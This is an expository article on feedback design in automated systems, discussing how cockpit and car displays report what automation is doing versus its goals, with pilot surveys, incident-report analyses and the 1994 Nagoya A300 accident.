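# Feedback design in automated systems: showing what a machine is doing without showing why

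## What a display can say about a machine: action, trigger, goal and next step

Feedback design is the part of human factors engineering that deals with which words, symbols, lights and sounds an automated system presents to the people who work with it, and when. Its classic settings are aircraft cockpits and the control rooms of power stations and refineries, but cars, drones and robots now raise the same problems. The operator is the person who supervises, uses or can override the machine, such as a pilot, driver or plant controller. Much of the operator's job is to watch the machine, judge whether it is doing the right thing, and step in when it is not. The operator depends heavily on the display to make that judgement.

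Most displays show what the machine is doing. A strip on the pilot's main screen shows the active autopilot mode, the setting that determines which rules the system follows, and a symbol on a dashboard lights up when the car brakes. Few displays show the machine's goal. It is hard to establish how much this omission matters, partly because researchers use "why" for several kinds of information.

Automatic braking in a car illustrates the differences between action, trigger, goal and next step. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a crate in its lane, and it brakes before the driver has touched the pedal. The dashboard could show any of five messages.

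| Kind of message | What it covers | What the dashboard could show |
|---|---|---|
| Action report | What the machine is doing now | "Car is braking" |
| Trigger | The event or condition that set off the action | "Obstacle ahead" |
| Reasoning | The steps or criteria by which the machine chose this action over others | "Next lane occupied: braking instead of steering around" |
| Goal | The state the machine is trying to reach or keep, whoever set it | "Avoiding a collision" |
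| Projection | What the machine will do next, or what will follow from its action | "Car will stop in 15 metres" |

### Three answers to "why"

A driver who asks why the car braked could reasonably accept three of these messages as the answer. "Because there is a crate in the road" gives the trigger, "because there was no room to go around it" gives the reasoning, and "so as not to hit anything" gives the goal. Everyday English uses "why" for all three, but the difference matters on a display because an operator can know one without knowing the others.

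When a car approaches a slower vehicle, either of two systems might brake. Automatic emergency braking aims to prevent a crash, while adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver has set and keeps a chosen gap to the car in front. The message "Car is braking, vehicle ahead" is true of both. If the vehicle ahead then turns off, cruise control speeds up again to the set speed, but emergency braking does not. A driver who is shown only the action and the trigger cannot tell whether the car will speed up again.

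A driver may know that the car brakes to avoid collisions and still see only empty road when it brakes. The driver needs to know the trigger to tell whether the sensors have picked up a child behind a parked van or the shadow of a bridge. A driver who knows both the trigger and the goal may still not know whether the car took account of the lorry close behind, which is part of its reasoning. A projection such as "car will stop in 15 metres" is useful even to someone who doesn't know why the car is stopping.

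When a display leaves out the machine's goal, people guess it, often correctly. Drivers can easily infer the goal behind "Obstacle ahead" because they also want to avoid hitting things. Guessing is much less reliable when somebody else has set the goal and the operator does not share it or has never heard of it, such as a fuel target that an airline has entered in the flight computer or a refinery engineer's cost limit. Leaving out the goal may therefore cause far more problems for a plant controller than for a driver.

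Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, reported on three years of research with crews at two US airlines who flew the Boeing 757, then an advanced, highly automated aircraft. The pilots were generally enthusiastic but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, errors and ability to manage the flight. Writers on automation credit Wiener with three questions that pilots ask about an automated system: what is it doing now, why is it doing that, and what will it do next?

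An action report shows what the machine is doing now, and a projection shows what it will do next. The "why" question can have several answers, as it can for the driver. If an aircraft stops climbing at 12,000 feet although the crew has selected 15,000, the pilot might want to know the trigger (the aircraft has reached an altitude limit stored in the programmed route), the reasoning (a limit in the route takes priority over the altitude the crew selected), or the goal (the autopilot is now holding 12,000 feet until the next point on the route). Later writers added "how did I get into this mode?" to Wiener's list, a question about the trigger of a change that has already happened.

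### The operator's picture of the machine

When a display does not show a machine's action, trigger, goal or next step, operators infer it from what they already believe about the machine. Psychologists call these beliefs a mental model. Lee and Seppelt's *Human Factors in Automation Design* defines it as a person's working knowledge of a system's dynamics, its structure and the causal relationships between its components. A mental model can be useful without being complete, but operators are liable to be surprised where it differs from the real machine.

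Lee and Seppelt use adaptive cruise control as an example. The system can be off, on standby, or active, and when active it controls either the car's speed or its distance to the vehicle ahead. The driver can change the state by pressing a button or the brake pedal, but the system also changes state by itself. It drops from active to standby when the situation calls for braking harder than 0.2 g (a fifth of the acceleration of gravity, which is fairly gentle braking) or when the car falls below a minimum speed, and it switches off if it detects a fault. The interface doesn't make these changes clear, so the driver can go on believing that the car is keeping its distance when it has stopped doing so.

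The method behind the example compares the machine's states with those in the driver's mental model as both go through the same events. Wherever the two don't match, the driver is likely to be surprised, though this is a prediction from a formal comparison, not a count of drivers who were surprised. A clear and timely action report ("cruise control on standby") would fix the mismatch in the example without stating the goal. Some of what observers describe as operators not understanding a machine is this kind of mismatch.

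In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) argues that poor feedback causes many of the troubles usually blamed on automation itself. Norman says people build their mental models of a system entirely from the "system image", which is the information available to them from the system, the environment and their instructions. Operators can therefore learn the designer's intentions only to the extent that these sources show them. Norman adds that once an operator has sent a command to an automated device, the device's feedback is the only way to update the operator's model.

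The system image includes more than the display. Operators can learn a machine's goals from a manual or a training course, and a pilot with ten years on one aircraft type may know them thoroughly even if no screen shows them. But if the goal changes during operation, training cannot tell the operator which one the machine is pursuing at a given moment. Differences in training also complicate experiments, since a volunteer with ten minutes of instruction has a much less complete system image than a professional.

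### Means and ends

Researchers have proposed several schemes for deciding what an operator needs to know, and they divide "why" differently. The oldest of the three most relevant here is the abstraction hierarchy, or means-ends hierarchy, of the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. It came out of safety research at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory that began in the 1960s with a concern for nuclear plants. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, report that the Risø group reviewed 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air transport accidents. The reviews indicated that accident-causing errors arose when operators faced situations that designers had not foreseen, or could not have. Prepared answers don't help in such situations, so the operator needs a description of the plant from which to work out a new one. The hierarchy, first published in a 1979 technical report, was an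 attempt to provide that description.

It describes one and the same system at several levels. For industrial processes Vicente and Rasmussen give five, and the braking car can illustrate each:

- **Functional purpose:** the purposes for which designers built the system. For the car, carrying people without collisions.
- **Abstract function:** the intended flows of mass, energy, information or value. The car must shed its energy of motion before it reaches the crate.
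- **Generalised function:** the basic functions that the system has to perform, here braking.
- **Physical function:** the characteristics of the components and their connections, such as brake pads, discs and hydraulic lines.
- **Physical form:** what those components look like and where they are.

The number and content of the levels vary from one kind of system to another, but each level is always the means to the level above it. Moving up therefore explains why something happens, and moving down explains how. For example, the pads grip the discs to brake the car, the car brakes to shed energy before it reaches the crate, and it sheds energy to avoid a collision. Moving down the same chain explains how the car avoids the collision.

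A machine therefore has no single goal for a display to show. "Slow to 30 km/h" is a goal for the brake hydraulics but a means for collision avoidance. A designer who wants to display the goal still has to choose the level at which to state it, and the operator may learn nothing new if the level is wrong.

Operators seem to move between levels. Rasmussen and Lind drew on event reports and control-room performance for *A Model of Human Decision Making in Complex Systems*. They describe operators who use knowledge of purpose, functions or physical details, depending on what they think the system requires at that moment. However, *Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* uses examples from power plants to argue that this scheme of levels has methodological and conceptual problems.

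The hierarchy's main limit here is its scope. It represents the system being controlled and what that system is for, but it has no level for the crate or for the choice to brake rather than steer. A display built strictly from the hierarchy could show many goals and still leave out the trigger and the machine's reasoning.

### Purpose, process and performance

John Lee and Katrina See (2004) identified three kinds of information that help a person trust automation as much as it deserves and no more. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable, predictable and capable it is. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why designers developed it and whether people are now using it as the designers intended.

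*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) illustrates purpose, process and performance with an unmanned ground vehicle. The operator should know that the vehicle's current purpose is to detect threats along a route. The operator should also know whether its algorithm only monitors an area or identifies threats within a certain distance (process), and that it tends to be unreliable on certain terrain but marks threats accurately (performance).

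Lee and See use "purpose" to mean what designers intended the automation to do, which stays the same from day to day. In the example from Chen and colleagues, it has a slightly different meaning: the vehicle's goal on a particular route. A manual can state the designers' intent, but only a live display can convey a goal that changes during the mission. Purpose in Lee and See's sense therefore covers part of what "goal" means here but leaves out the part an operator is most likely to need quickly. Process is closer to reasoning, though it describes how the automation works in general and need not explain any particular choice.

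### Three levels of transparency

The third scheme concerns transparency, a word with two nearly opposite meanings. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) distinguishes "seeing-through" from "seeing-into". Seeing-through means that the equipment is so unobtrusive that it seems to vanish, as someone steering a remote robot may want. Seeing-into means that the display shows what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. Research on displays for supervisors uses the second sense, so transparency is a property of the design and does not depend on how the operator interprets it.

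Chen and colleagues, most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, turned this idea into the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT. "Agent" is their word for a machine with some independence. They modelled it on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, comprehends what they mean together, and projects what will happen in the near future. SAT sorts the information on a display in parallel:

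- **Level 1:** the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- **Level 2:** its reasoning, together with the constraints and opportunities it takes into account when planning.
- **Level 3:** its projection of the future, including predicted consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty of those predictions.

The model puts goals in Level 1 with actions, and reasoning in Level 2. It is therefore a mistake to read Level 1 as "what" and Level 2 as "why", and an experiment that adds Level 2 to a Level 1 display may already have been showing the goal. The trigger has no fixed place in the model, since an obstacle could count as part of the current state or as a constraint on the plan.

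In Endsley's theory each stage builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate aspects. They suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action from Level 1 and the expected outcome from Level 3.

Sorting a display's information into levels is hard in practice. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a simulated robot "mule" that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. The Level 1 version of its display showed the robot's location, what it perceived around it, its remaining resources and its current goal. It also showed the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning, although the definitions suggest that this belongs in Level 2. The next version added the robot's top "motivator", such as time or the resources available. Later versions added predicted resource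 use and arrival time, and finally marks of uncertainty.

The robot's software ranks competing motivators, including accomplishing the mission and staying able to pursue future goals. These motivators are goals by the definition in the table above, because they are states the robot is trying to reach or keep, but they are more general than the destination on the map. They would be a level higher than the destination in Rasmussen's hierarchy. SAT splits the robot's goals between two levels, with the destination under Level 1 as a goal and the motivators under Level 2 as reasoning.

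Experimenters typically test what an operator has understood by pausing a simulation and asking about the machine's state and reasoning, or by asking the operator to predict what it will do. The robot-mule study used both kinds of question. Other experimenters rely on performance and ratings. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) recorded how accurately and quickly people accepted or rejected a machine's advice, and had them rate workload, trust and usability. A person can do well on all of these measures without being able to name the machine's goal.

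## Why displays came to report actions and leave out goals

The flight mode annunciator is the cockpit display strip that names the active autopilot and thrust modes. It shows little about the flight computer's goals. Several engineers and researchers who worked on cockpit automation have explained why, and none of them describes a decision to hide those goals.

### A display from aircraft without automatic guidance

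The MD-11, a three-engine airliner, has a flight computer that can manage a whole climb or descent. Feary, McCrobie and colleagues (1998), in *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, examined its annunciator in a NASA project that included engineers from Honeywell and Boeing. They divide the work of flying a route into five tasks, which the pilots and the automation share:

- Flight planning: computing the route, with its altitudes, speeds and times.
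- Navigation: working out where the aircraft is.
- Guidance: comparing that position with the current leg of the plan, then choosing targets (such as an altitude or a speed) and the control modes for reaching them.
- Control: adjusting pitch, roll, yaw and thrust to meet the targets.
- Stability augmentation: converting those adjustments into exact settings for the control surfaces and engines.

The MD-11's annunciator followed the displays of earlier aircraft such as the DC-10 and the Boeing 727. Pilots of those aircraft did the guidance themselves, so the displays covered only navigation, control and stability augmentation. This was reasonable at the time, since a pilot who has just decided to climb to 14,000 feet doesn't need a display to know why the aircraft is climbing. Designers kept the old scheme when the flight computer took over guidance.

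In an example from Feary and colleagues, the annunciator of a climbing MD-11 shows "CLB THRUST 14000", which means the engines are at climb thrust and the aircraft is heading for 14,000 feet. The altitude is a goal in a narrow sense, but the annunciator doesn't show where the figure came from or what it is for. The crew might have selected it, or the computer might have taken it from a restriction in the route. To find out, pilots have to combine information from the main flight display, the annunciator, the navigation display and several pages of the computer's keypad unit. According to Feary and colleagues, pilots did not receive the training this requires.

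This brief history does not draw on design records, but it explains an otherwise odd gap. By the late 1990s, the newest airliners had at least partial displays of flight planning, navigation and control, but none that showed guidance directly.

Norman's colleague Hutchins, who designed an alternative interface for NASA, observed that every mode display then in use represented autopilot modes as strings of text. Hutchins connected this with a theory that operators take in information, code it as symbols and reason with the symbols. Under that theory, an abbreviation is adequate if the operator knows what it stands for.

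### Goals spread over hundreds of rules

An engineer who wanted to add the goal to the annunciator would have had trouble finding it in the software. The MD-11's guidance software has 289 rules for selecting targets and control modes. Each rule only has to link a situation to a target or a mode, and the software can work without any statement of what the rules are for.

The number of possible targets makes this worse. *A Cognitive Engineering Analysis of the Vertical Navigation (VNAV) Function* (Sherry, Feary and colleagues, 2001) describes the software that manages an airliner's climb and descent. A typical version chooses its altitude target from 16 possibilities and its speed target from 26. Pilots generally know only the few that come up often. The altitude target is nearly always the one the pilot set on the control panel, but in rare cases the software picks another. For example, it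 may level the aircraft at 10,000 feet during a descent to slow down for the 250-knot limit that applies below that height. It will also level off at once if the pilot, while climbing, sets an altitude below the aircraft.

Sherry and colleagues did manage to reconstruct the goals of a NASA research version of this software. Their model has three steps:

- situation = f(inputs from the environment)
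- goal = f(situation)
- outputs = f(goal, available functions and values)

The machine needs only situations and outputs. The analysts added goals between them to give the behaviour a meaning, and grouped everything the software did under three: climb to the cruising level and hold it, maintain the cruising level, or descend to the point where the final approach begins. A designer who does this analysis can therefore recover goals from rules and display them, as the same researchers did in a redesigned annunciator. A system that has learned its behaviour from data may have no written rules to analyse.

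The analysis also showed that one annunciation, "PITCH" with "IDLE THRUST", could cover four situations. It appeared when the aircraft was stepping down to a lower cruising level, regaining its planned descent path after starting down late, joining the path after starting down early, or descending in a way that protected its speed. The last three share the goal of descending to the final approach, so adding that goal to the display would not help a pilot tell them apart. The pilot would need a more specific goal and probably the trigger as well, as in "regaining path after late descent".

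A hidden goal can still mislead pilots in this phase of flight. The computer calculates a descent path, a fixed line through the air, to save fuel and time within the route's restrictions. When air traffic control asks for a quicker descent, some pilots extend the airbrakes, but if the software is holding the path, the aircraft keeps descending at the same rate. Several airline pilots described this mode to the researchers as holding a vertical speed or an angle, which is close but wrong. A useful message here would be "Holding the computed path", which states a goal.

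Some of the considerations behind the path come from outside the cockpit and the software company. Feary and colleagues list airline policies, passenger comfort and the airline's cost index, a number that expresses the value of time relative to the cost of fuel. The pilot sees an altitude or speed that already reflects all of these.

Process plants have a related problem, though it concerns means more than goals. In *Representing human-automation challenges*, Andersson (2014) describes automation as a complex intermediary between the operator and the process, which can obscure how the system achieves its functions. Andersson proposes a matrix in which engineers set out the process, the control system, the interface and the knowledge the operator needs, so that they can find the gaps. If different people design these parts, the screen's designer may never have learned what a particular control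 loop was for.

### The cost of changing a display

Inheritance explains the first annunciators better than the latest ones. Mumaw (2021), in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, writes that researchers have known the faults of autopilot interfaces for more than three decades and that a handful of redesigns reduced pilots' confusion and errors. Yet interfaces on the newest airliners have changed little. Mumaw, who had worked on the problem at Boeing, attributes this to economics, since manufacturers want to keep common type ratings and reduce certification risk and training costs.

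A type rating qualifies a pilot to fly a particular type of airliner. If regulators treat a new model as a variant of an old one, the two can share a rating, and an airline can move its pilots between them with little extra training. A new annunciator weakens the case for a shared rating. The regulator also has to assess an unfamiliar design, whereas it has already approved the old one.

Even a modest redesign has other drawbacks. Sherry and colleagues proposed a separate button for following the computed descent path, so that one button would no longer produce six behaviours. The change would simplify the software, but it would add a control to the panel and leave pilots responsible for steering the aircraft towards the path. Sherry and colleagues thought training was the only remedy for aircraft already in service, but airlines were teaching only the basic features of the function and in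 effect leaving pilots to discover the rest and pass it on to one another. Mumaw later proposed a supplementary screen that airlines could retrofit, which avoids part of this difficulty.

Mumaw's explanation seems convincing for airliners, because the faults have been public for so long. But it applies equally to any change in the display, including clearer action reports. Cost explains why manufacturers kept an old display, but it does little to show whether the goal was the most important thing missing from it.

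### What design standards ask for

Since at least 2003, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has advised designers to show the machine's purpose. The current edition of its *Human Factors Design Standard* (2016) says that an automated system should keep users informed of its "operating mode, intent, function, and output" and should give them effective feedback on its actions "and the purpose of these actions". Under a third clause, automation "shall" act in a predictable way, so that users know what it is for and what effect it will have on the operation. All three clauses appear in the same words in *Automation*, a chapter of the 2003 edition.

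Such standards usually use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so only the clause about the purpose of the automation in general is mandatory among the three. The clause about the purpose of particular actions is a recommendation, and it doesn't specify how general the stated purpose should be.

The standard covers systems that the FAA itself acquires, mainly for air traffic control and its technical support, and doesn't govern airliner cockpits. For cockpits, the FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) added a certification rule with design requirements meant to minimise crew errors and help crews detect and manage any they make. A manufacturer could make progress towards both aims just by improving how displays report the system's actions.

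*Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)* (Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz, 2021) proposes a revision of the FAA standard that keeps the recommendation about the purpose of actions and adds one on transparency, under which users should be able to understand what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. These are Wiener's three questions, and the draft does not specify which kind of "why" is meant. For decision aids, which recommend a course of action, the draft calls for a rationale and gives the information behind the recommendation as an example, which is closer to a trigger or to reasoning than to a goal. The draft also turns the mandatory clause on predictability into a recommendation and removes that clause's mention of purpose.

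Design guidance for cars also starts with reporting what the system is doing. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, opens the general chapter of its guidance for partly automated vehicles with the current automation mode and status.

### Norman's case for more feedback

Norman has a simpler explanation for poor displays. A designer whose job is to automate some function has finished when the device works, and feedback to people seems secondary because "The automation itself doesn't need it!" An autopilot can hold a course without reporting anything to anyone. This would explain missing action reports just as well as missing goals, and Norman's argument turns out to be mostly about the former. It runs as follows:

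1. Automation works well in normal conditions, and accident rates have fallen as airlines have introduced it.
2. Equipment fails and unexpected events happen. Existing automation cannot deal with all of them, so people must be able to take over.
3. People can take over in time only if they already know the state of the system, and for that they need continual feedback.
4. Existing automation compensates for problems silently, so people don't get this feedback.
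5. The same trouble arises without automation when a human colleague is silent, and a talkative colleague in the autopilot's place would probably prevent it.

Norman blames poor feedback rather than automation itself. He also concludes that current systems are intelligent enough to take over the work but not to handle every abnormality or keep people informed, so designers should make them either less intelligent or more so.

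The main example for the fourth step is a China Airlines Boeing 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. In Norman's account, the autopilot corrected for the resulting turn until it could correct no further. The aircraft then rolled and fell 31,500 feet before the crew recovered control, and it was severely damaged. Norman's other autopilot case comes from a captain's 1987 report to a NASA safety database. The second officer was feeding all three engines from tank 2 but noticed the level in tank 3 was dropping. While the officer went to look at the wing, the captain saw that the control wheel was cocked to the right and had the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft began to roll. Fuel was pouring from the wing, and the autopilot had been compensating for an imbalance of about 2,000 pounds.

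Norman's example for the fifth step is a commuter aircraft that crashed while landing on Cape Cod in 1979. The first officer had warned that the approach was too low, and the captain, who may already have died of a heart attack, did not answer. The captain was also president of the airline and rarely answered such calls, so his silence did not seem unusual. In an earlier simulator study at United Airlines, captains had pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground, and the other crew members took 30 seconds to four minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

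In a thought experiment, a captain hands control either to the autopilot or to the first officer, who flies by hand. From the captain's point of view, the flying is automated in both cases. If an engine slowly lost power, the first officer would probably mention having to correct more and more and wonder what was happening. The autopilot would make the same corrections silently.

This is a good argument for feedback, but none of the cases depends on a missing goal. The crew of the 747 presumably knew that the autopilot was there to keep the aircraft steady. A line reading "Goal: hold course and altitude" would have been accurate throughout the loss of power but wouldn't have helped them. They needed an action report that showed the trend in how hard the autopilot was working compared with normal, and perhaps a projection of when it would reach its limit. The imaginary first officer's remark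 doesn't mention a goal or a cause either.

The fuel leak comes closest to involving a goal. To see that something was wrong, the second officer had to know which tank the fuel was supposed to come from. The officer already knew this, so displaying it would have added nothing. Norman points out that a machine would need the same information to detect such discrepancies in general, because it would have to work out what the control settings imply. The machine may therefore need some representation of purpose even when the operator doesn't need to see it.

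Norman also grants that the crews technically had the information they needed. These autopilots physically move the pilots' own controls, so anyone watching the control wheel could have seen the correction building up. While writing the paper, Norman took part in an informal re-enactment of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator. The second officer had read the incident report and still failed to notice the wheel. One informal session doesn't prove much, but it suggests that people can miss a correct indication in plain view. They could also overlook a permanent label stating the machine's goal.

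Making every indication more insistent does not solve the problem. Norman's example of how not to inform people is the overuse of alarms, where each instrument sounds a buzzer or flashes a message whenever its reading crosses a single threshold. Attempts at continual feedback had tended to irritate people as much as inform them. Norman thought any competent programmer could make an autopilot report unusual effort or a fuel discrepancy, but that nobody knew how to build a system that would recognise the next, different problem and mention it as naturally as a colleague would.

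Sherry and colleagues disagree with the proposal to make the machine more intelligent. In their view, building intelligent agents into the cockpit recreates difficult communication problems, because pilot and machine must each infer what the other intends. They would use the computing power to help pilots reason for themselves. Their separate button for the descent path is close to Norman's other option, a less intelligent machine. They still want the machine's intentions to be visible, and quote the aviation researcher Charles Billings's principle that each element of the system must know the others' intent.

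In *The Human Side of Automation*, Norman (2014) applies his earlier argument to partly automated cars, where a driver may have only one or two seconds to react. He now considers the most critical message to be that the automation is nearing the limits of its ability, and he repeats his warning that too many signals are worse than too few. He also proposes a different division of labour, in which the driver keeps deciding where to go, where to turn and how fast to travel while the car handles the precise steering and braking. Drivers who set the goals themselves would have much less need for a display that shows those goals.

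## What surveys, incident reports and accidents show

Norman based his argument on a few striking cases. Surveys suggest that automation also often surprised airline pilots in ordinary flying. They are less clear about what information the pilots lacked, because few of the questions distinguish the machine's goal from its actions or triggers.

### Surveys of airline pilots

Wiener surveyed Boeing 757 pilots in two rounds a year apart, receiving 166 and 133 responses. He asked whether they agreed that "there are still things that happen that surprise me" in the aircraft's automation. Feary and colleagues report that about 55% agreed. About 30% agreed with a second statement, that the aircraft still had modes and features they did not understand. Vakil and Hansman (2000), in *Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues*, note that over half of the pilots still reported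 surprises in the second round.

Later surveys gave similar results. In 1992, Sarter and Woods put the same two statements to another group of pilots, whom Feary and colleagues describe as Airbus A320 pilots. In this group, 67% agreed with the first statement and 40% with the second. In an Australian survey by the Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, 61% of pilots agreed that things about the automation surprised them, according to Sherry and colleagues. The Australian pilots also named the software that manages climb and descent as the feature of automated cockpits they disliked most.

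None of these statements mentions a display or a goal. A pilot who reports surprises may have missed a mode change, or may not have known what triggered it or what the computer was trying to achieve. One odd event in a year would also be enough for a pilot to agree.

Since 55% of pilots agreed with Wiener's first statement and only 30% with the second, at least a quarter reported surprises without agreeing that there were modes they did not understand. Some of them may have overrated their knowledge. Others may have understood the modes but lost track of which one was active, a problem that a clearer action report could fix.

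The most detailed of these surveys covers the MD-11. Feary and colleagues sent a questionnaire to all the line pilots who flew it for Federal Express, and 203 (37%) replied. The researchers considered this rate exceptionally high for a postal survey, but pilots with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Of those who replied, 77% had flown no other computerised aircraft, and almost half had come straight from the Boeing 727.

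The questionnaire defined an automation surprise as a manoeuvre that the automation commands and the pilot does not expect. It asked pilots how often they had experienced each of 13 kinds. The table gives seven of them, with percentages calculated from the number of pilots who chose each answer.

| What the pilot experienced | Always or usually | Occasionally |
|---|---|---|
| Automation slows the aircraft too early | 44% | 34% |
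| Unexplained altitude error message | 3% | 55% |
| Unpredictable speed targets during approach | 16% | 40% |
| Unpredictable speed targets during descent | 10% | 37% |
| Aircraft unable to meet an altitude restriction in descent | 5% | 37% |
| Unexpected levelling off | Under 1% | 6% |
| Descent below a charted altitude limit on approach | 0% | 1% |

The two NASA reports on this survey give different figures in the first row for pilots who had experienced early slowing at least occasionally. Feary and colleagues give 64% in their main text, while Sherry and colleagues give 78%. The 64% appears to be a slip, because the original counts support the higher figure. Twenty pilots answered "always", 70 "usually" and 70 "occasionally", which makes 160 out of 203, or 79% (adding the rounded percentages gives 78%).

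Of the 203 pilots surveyed, 186 said they "always" or "usually" used the automatic climb and descent function during descent. Sherry and colleagues write that only 20% used it, but they count only those who answered "always". The airline told its pilots to keep the function on for as long as possible, so the survey covers pilots who used it routinely.

The first row also shows a weakness in the question. If the aircraft slows too early on nearly every flight, its pilots almost certainly expect it. Many of the 44% were probably reporting dislike of the behaviour rather than surprise. One pilot wrote "Wrong, but predictable" next to the question about speed targets during approach. A display of the goal might have explained the early slowing to these pilots, but they could still have disagreed with it. Unexpected levelling off sounds much more like a real surprise, and only 13 of 202 pilots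 had experienced it more often than "seldom".

The written comments are more specific about what pilots wanted to know. One wanted to know the goal, dismissing a question about training on flight plan entries as "Irrelevant unless I can understand what PROF is trying to do" (PROF is the MD-11's name for the climb and descent function). Another complained about the function's reasoning in descent, unable to find "any consistent logic behind it". Ten of the 45 pilots who commented on the annunciator and symbols liked them as they were. Others said they had to look elsewhere in the cockpit for the rest of the information.

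Pilots also wanted more training. Only 17% thought they needed no more training on how the function works in descent, and only 8% thought they needed no more on how it chooses speeds. Both figures are equally consistent with pilots not knowing the function's goal and with their not knowing the reasoning behind its actions.

In a web survey with 93 responses, Vakil and Hansman asked pilots to describe the mode changes they found most complicated. They then measured a selection of these changes with a method from computer science that counts the independent paths through a program. The changes had many such paths, meaning that many conditions determine whether the mode changes and what the next target is. This suggests that the triggers and logic of mode changes give pilots a good deal of trouble even when they know a mode's general purpose.

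These figures all come from the 1980s and 1990s, and from professionals formally trained on their aircraft. They are a poor guide to how often automation surprises pilots today, and a worse one for drivers of partly automated cars.

### Incident reports

Surveys record what pilots remember and believe in general. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US database, holds accounts of particular events. Pilots file reports voluntarily and receive a degree of amnesty in return.

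Vakil and two colleagues at MIT searched the reports from 1990 to 1994 for 14 terms connected with automation, such as "annunciator", "mode" and "capture". The search returned 300 reports, and they kept the 184 that concerned problems between crews and automation. Feary and colleagues give the causes:

- Mistakes in entering the flight plan: 46%.
- A failure, such as a hardware fault or a discrepancy in the database: 34%.
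- Failure to notice or anticipate a mode change: 20%.
- Insufficient knowledge of the system: 18%.
- Poor coordination between crew members: 14%.

The figures add up to more than 100% because about 30% of the incidents fell into more than one category.

Feary and colleagues call all 184 events automation surprises. That is too broad if the term applies only when the machine was working as designed, since about a third of the reports involved a failure. Vakil and Hansman's looser label, "flight crew automation issues", seems more accurate.

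No category covers crews who did not know the machine's goal, so we cannot tell from the count how common this was. The largest group may still be relevant, because a crew that enters the wrong waypoint believes the aircraft is heading for one place while the computer is steering for another. A clear display of the destination could expose the mistake. But a destination is a goal only in the narrow sense of a target, and the crew could already find it on other screens. For the 20% who missed or failed to anticipate a mode change, an action report, a trigger or a projection would be a more obvious remedy than a display of the goal.

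Feary and colleagues also describe incidents in which pilots discovered the problem from basic instruments such as the altimeter. These crews knew what the aircraft was doing but not what state the automation was in. The difference matters because pilots mostly monitor the climb and descent function by watching the aircraft's path. According to Sherry and colleagues, pilots infer what the computer is doing from altitude, vertical speed, pitch and thrust, and are surprised when the path doesn't match their expectations. They usually infer correctly in familiar situations, but rare ones require deep knowledge of the software's rules.

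The reports are a selective sample. Vakil and Hansman note that a single typing error can lead a pilot to file a report, which may exaggerate the share of data-entry mistakes. They classed 62.7% of the incidents as problems with altitude or speed. Air traffic control radar measures altitude much more precisely than position, so controllers are more likely to notice altitude errors, and pilots may report them more often for that reason. Crews also have less reason to file a report when they correct a surprise before breaking any rule.

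The 184 reports also don't indicate a rate, since the researchers did not compare them with the number of flights. Other problems were certainly common. Feary and colleagues cite an estimate that the database received about 8,000 reports of altitude deviations a year. The causes included distraction, fatigue and misheard instructions, as well as poor understanding of the automation.

### Nagoya: the crew knew the mode

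Accident investigators can compare a crew's words with the aircraft's movements second by second. They can then ask what the crew had already learned from the display and what the display had not shown.

On 26 April 1994, China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R, crashed while approaching Nagoya in Japan. Seven of the 271 people on board survived, according to a letter from the US accident investigation agency, the NTSB (1994). While flying by hand, the first officer accidentally triggered a lever that selects go-around mode, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs. The crew still wanted to land. An Oregon State University page presents the accident as an example of a conflict in goals between the automation and the crew.

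The sequence below comes from the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), the official Japanese account. Times are in seconds from when the first officer moved the lever at about 1,070 feet.

- **5 seconds:** The captain tells the first officer that he has triggered the go-around lever, and soon afterwards tells him to disengage it.
- **13 seconds:** Both autopilots come on, in go-around mode, while the first officer is pushing the control wheel to lower the nose.
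- **25 seconds:** The captain sees that the annunciator still shows GO AROUND and tells the first officer so.
- **32 seconds:** The autopilots have moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface at the tail, to its full nose-up position.
- **40 seconds:** The captain points out go-around mode again.
- **44 seconds:** The first officer disconnects the autopilots, then says "I still cannot push it down".
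- **52 seconds:** An automatic protection against stalling raises the thrust towards maximum. The nose rises further.
- **58 seconds:** The captain takes over the controls.
- **81 seconds:** The nose is pointing almost 53 degrees above the horizon, and the aircraft has probably stalled.
- **100 seconds:** The aircraft hits the ground.

The first officer pushed the wheel to lower the nose, which moved the elevators, the hinged parts at the back of the tail. The autopilots responded by moving the stabiliser to raise the nose. On this aircraft, pushing the wheel did not disconnect an autopilot in go-around mode. The first officer seems to have tried three times to adjust the stabiliser with a switch, but that switch does not work while an autopilot is on.

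The annunciator at Nagoya showed the active mode, GO AROUND. This reported the action and came very close to naming the goal, because any airline pilot knows that going around means giving up the landing and climbing. The captain also knew what had triggered the mode. Adding the line "Goal: climb away from the runway" would have given the crew almost no new information.

The crew needed to know how to leave the mode and that the stabiliser was moving. Pressing the landing mode button was not enough to leave the mode, because the pilots first had to select other modes for both horizontal and vertical guidance. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed 12 factors behind the accident, including the lack of a warning that directly alerted the crew to the stabiliser's abnormal position. It also found that the crew did not sufficiently understand the mode change or what happens when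 a pilot overrides the autopilot, and it partly blamed unclear descriptions in the manufacturer's manual.

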